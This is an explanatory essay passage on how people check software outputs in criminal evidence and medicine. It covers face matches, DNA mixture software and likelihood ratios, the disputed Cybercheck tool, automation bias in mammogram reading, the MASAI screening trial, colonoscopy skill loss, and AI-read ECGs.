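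Requiring police to disclose the software's role would let judges ask about it. Lawmakers in New Jersey are considering a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. But even an officer who follows a rule that treats matches only as leads can make a mistake if the rule doesn't define corroboration. The officer may compare the photographs, see a strong likeness, and believe that this corroborates the match. The rule would be safer if it required evidence that didn't depend on the suspect's appearance, such as phone location or travel records.

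Fingerprint units have tried to reduce bias by changing the order of the work. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police unit whose examiners finish analysing the mark from the crime scene before they see any candidate print. Otherwise they might find details in a smudged mark because they had just seen them in a clear print. The unit has also considered hiding the software's scores and shuffling the candidates. This would make the examiners' judgment more independent of the software but also hide a ranking that is usually informative, and the unit wants more research first.

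### Two people to check a match

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems. It names automation bias and requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of it. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as from camera footage, nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the two-person requirement if they consider it disproportionate. The exemption could cover investigations like the ones that led to the arrests of Lipps and Osorio. Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the date to 2 December 2027.

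How much a second person helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose two officers each accept 72% of correct matches and 25% of wrong ones, like Howard's volunteers. If their errors were independent, both would accept 52% of the correct matches and only about 6% of the wrong ones. A candidate who started with a 1 in 11 chance of being the culprit would then have about a 45% chance if both officers accepted the match. But the software selected the face for its likeness to the culprit, so a lookalike who fools one officer will often fool the other. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 22%, the same as with one officer. The legal requirement of competence may matter more than the number of people, since White's specialist examiners did much better than the officers who used the software every day.

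## Forensic software that no analyst can recompute

A detective with a facial recognition match can at least compare the two faces. But when several people have handled a gun, their DNA shows up as overlapping peaks on a chart, and an analyst often can't tell by looking whether a suspect's DNA is among them. Many laboratories now use software that tries possible combinations of contributors and calculates how strongly the chart indicates that the suspect is one of them. The calculation has far too many steps for anyone to repeat by hand.

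### Why mixtures defeat the eye

A forensic DNA profile covers about twenty places on the genome, called loci, where a short sequence repeats a number of times that varies between people. The versions, called alleles, are named after their number of repeats. Everyone inherits one allele from each parent, so a good sample from one person shows one or two peaks at each locus, and an analyst can compare these directly with a suspect's.

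In a DNA mixture, the peaks of several people overlap. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US standards institute NIST, compares this to several fingerprints left on the same spot, where it is unclear which ridge belongs to which finger. Two people may share an allele, so one tall peak can come from either or both. Copying the DNA also adds small false peaks beside the real ones and sometimes loses a real allele. Often nobody can say how many people contributed. These problems have become more common because laboratories can now get a profile from a few skin cells.

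*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a 2016 report by the White House's science advisers, PCAST, describes how badly experts disagreed about such charts when they relied on their own judgment. In one study, Dror and Hampikian gave 17 DNA examiners the evidence from a real rape case. The two original examiners had both said that a man could not be excluded as a contributor, and they knew that another suspect had accused him as part of a plea bargain. The 17 knew nothing about the case. Only one of them agreed with the original examiners, and 12 excluded the man. In a Virginia murder case that ended in a death sentence, the prosecutor told the jury that the chance of a coincidental match was 1 in 1.1 billion. William Thompson, who studies forensic evidence, later argued that it was closer to 1 in 2.

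### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

Probabilistic genotyping software has largely replaced this kind of judgment. The two best-known programs are STRmix, from a government-owned research institute in New Zealand, and TrueAllele, from the US company Cybergenetics. STRmix starts by proposing a genotype (a pair of alleles at each locus) for every contributor, along with how much DNA each person left and how far it had decayed. It calculates the peaks this would produce and compares them with the real ones. It then changes the proposal at random and tends to keep changes that improve the fit. After many thousands of rounds, the genotypes it has returned to most often are the ones that best explain the chart. Because the changes are random, two runs on the same data give slightly different answers. *When algorithms testify* points out that the analyst still makes some important decisions. These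 usually include how many contributors to assume.

The result is a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the same evidence E:

LR = P(E if the suspect contributed) / P(E if an unknown person contributed instead)

Suppose a stain contains DNA from a victim, who has alleles 12 and 14, and from one other person. The chart shows 12, 14 and 16. If no allele has gone missing, the other person has one of three genotypes. The figures below are invented.

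| Other person's genotype | Probability of the observed peak heights (relative) | Share of the population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14, 16 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 12, 16 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 16, 16 | 0.1 | 1% |

If the suspect has alleles 14 and 16, the top of the ratio is 0.8. The bottom is an average over everyone who might have left the DNA instead:

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.035

The other 93% of people would have produced different peaks, so they add nothing. The ratio is 0.8/0.035, or about 23. An analyst who ignored the peak heights would get 1/0.07, or about 14, so the heights strengthened the evidence. If loci are independent, their ratios multiply, and ten loci like this one would give about 40 trillion. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect didn't contribute.

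A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds from before the test, but it is easy to misread as the probability of guilt. Suppose the ratio is 10,000 and any of 100,000 men in a city could have left the DNA. If there is no other evidence against the suspect, the odds that he left it are 1 to 99,999 before the test and about 1 to 10 after it, so the DNA probably came from someone else. A prosecutor might wrongly tell the jury that there is only one chance in 10,000 that it did. If other evidence had already made the suspect as likely as not to be the source, the same ratio would leave almost no doubt that he was. The factor of five by which a failed polygraph raised the odds of guilt is also a likelihood ratio and has the same limitation.

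Knowing for certain whose DNA was found would still not prove that person guilty. Someone can pick up another person's DNA in a handshake and leave it on a door, and Butler and colleagues stress that the ratio does not show how or when the DNA got there.

### One drug package, two programs

In 2023 Thompson published a study of a California case in which he had advised the prosecution. The defendant was accused of possessing drugs. Results from both programs suggested that his DNA was not on a plastic bag, but they differed greatly in strength. STRmix calculated that the evidence was 24 times as probable if he had not contributed DNA as if he had. TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. For someone who started at even odds, the chance that the defendant had contributed would be 4% after the STRmix result and less than one in a million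 after the TrueAllele result.

Thompson wrote that such a gap raises concern that one or both programs may be untrustworthy. He attributed part of the gap to a threshold setting. Laboratories usually ignore peaks below a minimum height because small peaks may be noise. The laboratory using STRmix had set this threshold at 40 units, while TrueAllele has no threshold and models the noise instead. Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, and his colleagues Butt and Wilson wrote in their *Commentary on* Thompson's article (2024) that TrueAllele therefore used 210 peaks and STRmix only 24. They also reran STRmix at other thresholds.

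| Program and threshold | Peaks used | How many times as probable the evidence is if he did not contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STRmix, 90 units | 11 | 3.35 |
| STRmix, 40 units (as reported in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| STRmix, 20 units | 38 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, 10 units | 54 | 4.8 million |
| TrueAllele | 210 | at least 1.2 million |

Perlin and colleagues conclude that more data gave more information, although STRmix's result was stronger with 38 peaks than with 54. STRmix's own developers also found that the gap shrank when they lowered the threshold. In their reply, *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023), they count 11 extra peaks between 25 and 40 units, of which seven don't fit the defendant and four do.

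Thompson recommended that analysts routinely rerun the software with different thresholds and, in cases like this one, assuming an extra contributor, and that they report any large differences. The developers strongly object that a range of ratios can't show which one is right, and that the practice would tempt analysts to choose the result they wanted. To show how that could happen, they ran the sample with the threshold at 10 units and assumed three contributors, though they saw no sign of a third. The ratio against his having contributed fell to only 4 to 1.

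The developers are right that only tests on known mixtures can show which setting works best. But a judge who hears only the figure of 24 cannot know that a different threshold would have produced a figure in the millions. The case did not settle who was right, because it ended without a trial when the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge and the defendant accepted a plea agreement.

### The Hillary trial

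The programs in the California case supported the same conclusion, but they disagreed in the case of Nick Hillary, whom prosecutors in upstate New York accused of murdering a boy, Garrett Phillips. The evidence was a trace of DNA from under Phillips's fingernail, of which Hillary could have contributed only about 1%. STRmix gave a ratio of about 300,000 in favour of his having contributed. Perlin reported in an email that TrueAllele had found no statistical support for a match and that most of its runs weighed against Hillary having contributed.

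The judge ruled the STRmix result inadmissible in August 2016 because of insufficient validity testing, according to PCAST (2017), and Hillary was later acquitted. TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, says STRmix excluded Hillary at most thresholds and included him at 50 units. Cybergenetics is a competitor, but STRmix's developers also think the different thresholds plausibly explain the disagreement. The acquittal doesn't establish whose DNA was under the fingernail, so even in this case we can't tell which program was right.

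### Testing on known mixtures

The STRmix developers borrow an analogy from the forensic scientist Charles Berger, in which two weather forecasters disagree and only their track records show which one to believe. Laboratories can build a similar record for DNA software by mixing samples from known donors and checking whether the software includes the right people as contributors.

Testing the size of a ratio is harder, because Butler and colleagues say that no sample has a "single, true likelihood ratio". It depends on the model and its assumptions. But there is a way to test ratios in bulk. If the model is right, the average ratio among people who did not contribute is exactly 1:

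Σ P(E if not) × [P(E if contributed) / P(E if not)] = Σ P(E if contributed) = 1

On average, then, at most one non-contributor in 10,000 can have a ratio of 10,000 or more, because a larger share would push the mean ratio above 1. If a laboratory compares its mixtures with 100,000 non-contributors and far more than ten of them reach 10,000, the software's ratios are too high. Computers can generate millions of non-contributor profiles, but people have to prepare the mixtures, and a result from easy mixtures may not hold for hard ones.

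PCAST's main concern in 2016 was this lack of variety. It judged that the two programs appeared reliable for mixtures of three people if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA and there was enough DNA overall. Beyond that, there was little published evidence. For mixtures of four people, two TrueAllele studies had used 7 and 17 different mixtures, and two STRmix studies had used 2 and 3. The developers had done most of the studies. The 1% of the DNA that Hillary may have contributed was far outside the tested range.

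PCAST then met both developers. John Buckleton, of STRmix, agreed that testing with different kinds of mixtures was necessary. Perlin argued that it was unnecessary, because it was mathematically impossible for his method to implicate the wrong person. PCAST was not persuaded, and the argument does seem weak. The arithmetic in the example above is correct, but if the assumed chance of losing an allele is wrong, the ratio will be wrong too. Perlin and colleagues reply that he gave PCAST 34 validation studies, 14 of which measured false inclusions, and that published tests of TrueAllele now cover mixtures of up to ten people.

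The evidence for STRmix has also grown. According to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a study of 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories found that STRmix performed consistently across different equipment and mixture ratios. Its results for mixtures also generally came within a factor of ten of those from EuroForMix, a program whose code is public. This agreement is reassuring, though both programs could share a mistaken assumption.

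Butler and colleagues call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for interpreting DNA mixtures, but they found that the public test data lacked the detail outsiders would need to judge how reliable it is. They also don't think an overall accuracy figure can be applied to a particular case, because judging reliability in that case requires tests on samples of similar difficulty. Several laboratories offered to show NIST their unpublished tests in private. The reviewers declined because the public would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

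### Cybercheck

Cybercheck seemed to offer police evidence of where a suspect was, which a face match can't provide. Its maker, the Canadian company Global Intelligence, said the software searched public web information to assemble a person's "cyber profile" from email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers. Its reports then stated that the profile had connected to a wireless device near a crime scene. Cybercheck's creator, Adam Mosher, put its accuracy above 90%, according to Crime and Justice News. By 2023 nearly 300 agencies had used it in almost 8,000 cases, according to The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*.

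Prosecutors in Akron, Ohio, charged a man named Mendoza with murder after a Cybercheck report placed his profile near the scene of a shooting two years earlier. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a company employee who was asked how the tool could have data on such old connections and replied that there was "no specific single source of information". According to WIRED, a report in a Texas murder case stated with "97.25 percent accuracy" that a suspect's profile had connected to a LaserJet printer near the roadside field where deputies found the body. A figure that exact would normally come from checking many answers against known facts. Defence lawyers said nobody independent had vetted the tool.

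In one respect, Cybercheck's reports were easier to check than a likelihood ratio, because they named a device at a location that someone could visit. Detectives in Aurora, Colorado, visited one such address. WIRED reports that the resident had lived there for more than 20 years and had never had a router by the name in the report. Police could also have run a simple blind test by asking Cybercheck where their own officers' phones had been on dates for which they already knew the answer.

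In Colorado, defence lawyer Eric Zale hired private investigators to examine Mosher's background after learning that prosecutors planned to call him as an expert witness, according to WIRED. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against Zale's client. In April 2024, Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, and a colleague filed a motion in another Akron murder case alleging that Mosher had lied under oath about his expertise. Mosher did not respond to questions about the filing, and the company declined to comment, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

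By 2024 a New York judge had barred Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted. The AI Incident Database lists four Ohio murder cases in which prosecutors withdrew Cybercheck evidence, and a fifth in which the court excluded it after Mosher withheld the source code. But police had already acted on some of Cybercheck's reports. New York state police cited Cybercheck in a 2023 complaint against Edward Holley over a murder committed twenty years earlier. *News 12 uncovers 'questionable' AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) describes messages showing that an investigator and Mosher knew that county prosecutors had concerns about Cybercheck.

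### Source code and the burden of proof

Defendants have also asked to see the code of software with a much better record than Cybercheck's. Police in New Jersey arrested Corey Pickett in 2017 after a shooting that killed one person and wounded another. The program TrueAllele linked him to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Jersey Appeals Court Rules That Defendant Can Review the Proprietary DNA* (2021). The trial court protected the code as a trade secret, as courts in other states had done. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the appeals court ruled that a defence expert could examine it before the hearing on whether to admit the evidence. A defendant has to show a particular need for access, and the expert has to keep the code confidential.

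Upturn (2020), a non-profit that supported Pickett's request, argued that programmers can introduce serious errors even when the science is sound. Testing may not reveal them. If a fault affects one sample in 1,000, a test on 300 mixtures has a 74% chance of missing it, while someone reading the code might find it. But reading the code won't show whether the model's assumptions fit real DNA, which tests on known mixtures are meant to check. STRmix (2021) complained that some briefs in the case contained false statements about its own software.

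In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that the system worked. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, went wrong in the 1990s by basing its recommendation on computer evidence on simple breath-alcohol testers. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned, but the people who ran local post offices could not do this when Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, showed money missing that they had not taken. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports that more than 900 wrongful prosecutions followed and many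 of the accused went to prison. In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the rule, but noted that cases could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that the presumption was still in place that March, when one member of the House of Lords called it an "absurdity" and members discussed changing court procedure instead.

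## AI advice on mammograms, which doctors can read for themselves

A radiologist can check AI advice on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, by looking at the same image as the software, which nobody can do with a likelihood ratio from a DNA program. Yet in experiments, radiologists have missed many of the software's mistakes, despite their years of practice at reading mammograms. Even so, in the largest completed randomised trial, screening with AI found more cancers than screening without it.

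### Twelve wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had made up. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

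| Who read the mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct on all 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |
| Someone who copied every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The two less experienced groups would have done better by copying every suggestion, even though three in ten were wrong. They misrated about a fifth of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced readers but was surprised that they also affected the experts.

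The gap between the first two columns overstates the damage. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, and the correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that wrong suggestions were far more common than in real use and that no patient's care depended on the answers. He concludes that the experiment shows that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. Rarer errors would do less harm in total, but each one might be more persuasive because radiologists would be more used to seeing the software get it right.

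Some of this susceptibility may have little to do with machines. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

People who can read the images may at least come to distrust a bad program. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave radiographers and students bone X-rays with feedback from a program that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The participants' trust in the program fell during the study, although each saw only three examinations and never learned the right answers. Wrong feedback did not improve their accuracy.

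### False alarms and missing marks

Experienced radiologists can often recognize when software has raised a false alarm. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested this with a commercial program that marks aneurysms, or bulges in brain arteries. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the program, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the program had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm.

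The three inexperienced readers were certain that these spots were not aneurysms in 19 of 30 ratings without the program, but in 7 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 9 times without the program and 21 times with it. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without it. The moderately experienced readers were certain in 18 ratings without it and 14 with it, a difference that could be chance.

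The study had only three readers in each group, so it can't establish that experts are immune. The inexperienced readers also did better in one respect with the program: they found all of the real aneurysms with it, compared with 69% without it.

Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up on a mark even if they doubted it showed an aneurysm. Trainee radiologists may have acted similarly in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which they read breast images. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the trainees categorized the case correctly, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate 19.4% of the time.

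Many of Kim's readers worried little that the program might miss aneurysms, because they assumed its makers had designed it to catch nearly everything. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied what happens when an AI misses something. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they reread them with a commercial program that marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. The researchers had selected the cases so that the program missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

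On the 14 mammograms where the program had marked something in a healthy breast, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the women with the program and 21% without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this improvement as a sign that the readers' scepticism towards the marks was fairly well judged. But the scores attached to the marks may also have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, which scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without the program, and two did with it.

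Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to recall women in the second round, which would explain both the extra missed cancers and the fewer false alarms. The design can't rule this out because readers always used the AI in the second round. Kim's study avoided the problem because its readers used AI for half of the scans in each session.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the program missed, the readers' gaze settled on a point 0.44 times per second with the program and 0.47 times without it. On the false alarms, each pause was slightly shorter with the program (0.54 seconds) than without it (0.56). Correct output from the program didn't change how they looked at the images. The researchers suggest that readers searched less hard when the program failed to mark the right place. This may partly explain the loss in sensitivity, but a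 6% drop in the rate of pauses seems small by comparison. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the program hadn't marked it.

An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), with AI their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds looking at lesions instead of 4.4. Concentrating on the areas the AI marks helps if the tumour is in one of them, but makes it easier to overlook a tumour elsewhere.

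A false alarm is also quicker to check than a possible miss. The mark shows the radiologist where to look, and a few seconds may be enough to dismiss it. To check that the software hasn't missed anything, the radiologist has to search the whole image as if there were no software, and so loses much of the time the software was supposed to save.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence in favour of AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

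*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which include interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
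| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it did.

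Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers. It rose mainly because radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. So most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within the two years. Some would presumably have turned up at a later screening, in which case AI helped find them earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them would be overdiagnosis. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says the extra cancers were mostly small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so its results don't show how much the women benefited.

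Not every interval cancer is a radiologist's mistake, either. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw no sign of cancer in 69% of them. Some of those tumours may have grown after the screening, in which case even a perfect reading could not have found them.

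### How misleading advice can still help

The results of the experiments and the trial are compatible because the AI advice in the experiments contained many more errors. In Taib's test set, the program missed 35% of the cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening and 45% of interval cancers.

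Of 100 cancers that radiologists would find without AI, the program would give 13 a score below its highest. If radiologists then became worse at finding these 13 by the same proportion as Taib's readers, they would miss about six of them, by a rough calculation.

For every 100 cancers found at screening in MASAI's standard group, there were about 35 interval cancers. The program would give about 16 of those its top score. If those scores led radiologists to find more than six of the 16, screening would find more cancers overall, even though the program's mistakes had misled them in other cases. Earlier detection of cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening round would add to the gain. The calculation is only illustrative, because a top score doesn't guarantee that the program marked the right place or that a radiologist would see the tumour there.

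False alarms seem to have done little harm in the MASAI trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* says that about 90% of mammograms went to a single reader, so the rest, about 100 women in every 1,000, must have had the top score. In the trial's interim results, radiologists recalled only 22 women in every 1,000 for more tests. Even if all 22 had the top score, they cleared at least 78 of every 100 women with that score. The radiologists clearly did not treat a top score as a diagnosis, although it is not a recommendation to recall someone.

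MASAI tested a whole screening process, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the AI's marks and how much from giving the riskiest mammograms two readers. When its final results came out, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

Results from elsewhere are encouraging but less conclusive. In a non-randomised German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Experience with computer-aided detection, an older kind of software, is a reason for caution. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that American clinics adopted it widely before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to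 show the expected benefit. A larger trial began in England in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that experienced radiologists who are used to a program performing well may not notice if an update to it or to the X-ray machine makes the program perform worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its program on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

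### Colonoscopies without the software

A radiologist can check AI advice only if she can still read a mammogram well herself. A Polish study of colonoscopy suggests that doctors who work with AI may get worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can help by marking possible adenomas on the screen. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors using the software found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors working without it.

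Budzyń and colleagues, whose 2025 study Sánchez reviews, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors did 1,443 of these procedures. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

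The main objection is that something else may have changed at the same time. Sánchez mentions a general trend, a different mix of patients and the time of year. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found lower detection after exposure to AI, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Similar centres that hadn't introduced AI would have been a useful comparison.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have become less vigilant because they were used to the software pointing things out, and this might be easier to reverse. The study didn't follow them long enough to show whether the effect lasts.

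A loss of skill would matter even in a hospital where the software is always on because, as the arithmetic of disagreement showed, people find it harder to notice a machine's faults as their own accuracy falls. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly measure how well doctors perform without AI, though nobody yet knows how often this would be needed.

### Asking the doctor and the machine separately

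Pesapane advises young radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's output. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that the person never see the output. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's judgment either, breaks the tie.

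Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments about matters such as skin cancer, colonoscopy images, deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews. They paired up people who had judged the same case without AI and calculated what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points on average.

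The tree's overall advantage over advice came from the cases in which the AI was right. It did worse than advice when the AI was wrong.

| When a person and the AI disagreed | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person with advice ended up correct | 34% | 80% |
| Second person in the tree was correct | 71% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their first answer, right or wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time overall, so this caused more errors than it prevented. In Dratsch's experiment, by contrast, radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. In several of Berger's datasets, people had committed to an answer before they saw the advice and may have been reluctant to give it up, which could explain part of the difference.

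Suppose each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. The tree is then right with probability

pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.8, the tree is right 83% of the time. People who respond to advice at the rates in the table would be right 75% of the time, and the AI alone would be right 80% of the time. In practice the errors are not fully independent. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, which suggests that the cases the AI got wrong were also hard for people.

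The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. This adds work where one person would otherwise decide alone, but breast screening often uses two readers already. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that replaced one of the two radiologists with AI. One radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, with half as many independent human readings, although 38% more cases went to arbitration, where radiologists settle disagreements.

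The tree depends on people being able to judge the case for themselves. On the fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate, while people without help were 51% accurate, barely better than chance. By the formula, the tree would be right only about 69% of the time. Following the AI every time would be much better, provided someone had already established how accurate it was.

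## Medical AI that reads signals doctors cannot see

Berger's hybrid confirmation tree brings in a second person to break ties, which doesn't help if neither person can see what the machine has detected. Software can infer a weak heart from an electrocardiogram (ECG) that looks normal to a cardiologist, a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management* (Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2021) describes the patterns that AI finds in ECGs as "largely unrecognizable to human interpreters". Doctors can still learn whether the software is right, but they need evidence other than the tracing or the image.

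### A weak heart in a normal-looking ECG

The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main chamber that is pumped out with each beat. In a healthy heart, it is more than half. A low ejection fraction is treatable but may cause no symptoms at first, so doctors often miss it. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, measures the ejection fraction directly but costs too much to give to everyone, while an ECG is cheap and takes seconds.

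In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (2019), Attia, Kapa and colleagues trained a neural network on ECGs from 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients who had also had an echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart. The network estimates from an ECG the chance that the ejection fraction is 35% or lower. During training, a program compares each estimate with the ultrasound result and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. Nobody specifies which features of the ECG to use. Because the right answers came from ultrasound rather than from cardiologists reading the ECGs, the network could learn patterns that cardiologists had never noticed. VeriPol, the Spanish police software, lacked this advantage because its training labels were one officer's opinions.

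The network flagged 86.3% of those with a weak heart and cleared 85.7% of the rest when tested on 52,870 other patients. Carter, Johnson and Strom (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, found similar rates (84.5% and 83.6%) for a commercial program at four US sites, where 7.9% of 13,960 patients had an ejection fraction of 40% or lower. The table applies their rates to 1,000 patients like theirs and to a group in which weak hearts are rarer.

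| Per 1,000 patients | 79 have a weak heart | 20 have a weak heart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak hearts flagged | 67 | 17 |
| Weak hearts missed | 12 | 3 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 151 | 161 |
| Chance that a flagged patient has a weak heart | 31% | about 10% |

When the software flags a patient, the odds of a weak heart rise about fivefold. A failed polygraph raises the odds of guilt by the same factor at the National Research Council's strict threshold. The software is much more useful because a doctor can send a flagged patient for an ultrasound and soon know whether the heart is weak. To order the scan, the doctor only has to think a weak heart is likely enough to be worth checking for.

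A negative result is harder to check. Carter and colleagues suggest that doctors could put off an ultrasound after a negative result if nothing else points to a heart problem. Only 1.6% of the patients whom the program cleared had a weak heart. But a doctor who puts off the scan won't find out which patients those are until they develop symptoms or have a scan for another reason.

Even an ultrasound may not settle whether a flag was a mistake. Attia and colleagues followed patients whose ultrasound had shown no weakness, and those the network had flagged were about four times as likely as the rest to develop a weak heart later. The network may have picked up early signs of disease. The GT200's manufacturer also explained false alarms, by saying the device was reacting to invisible traces. Nobody could test that explanation, whereas Attia and colleagues tested theirs by waiting to see who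 became ill. Still, when a flagged patient has a normal scan, the doctor can't tell them whether the network has detected early disease or made an error.

### The EAGLE trial

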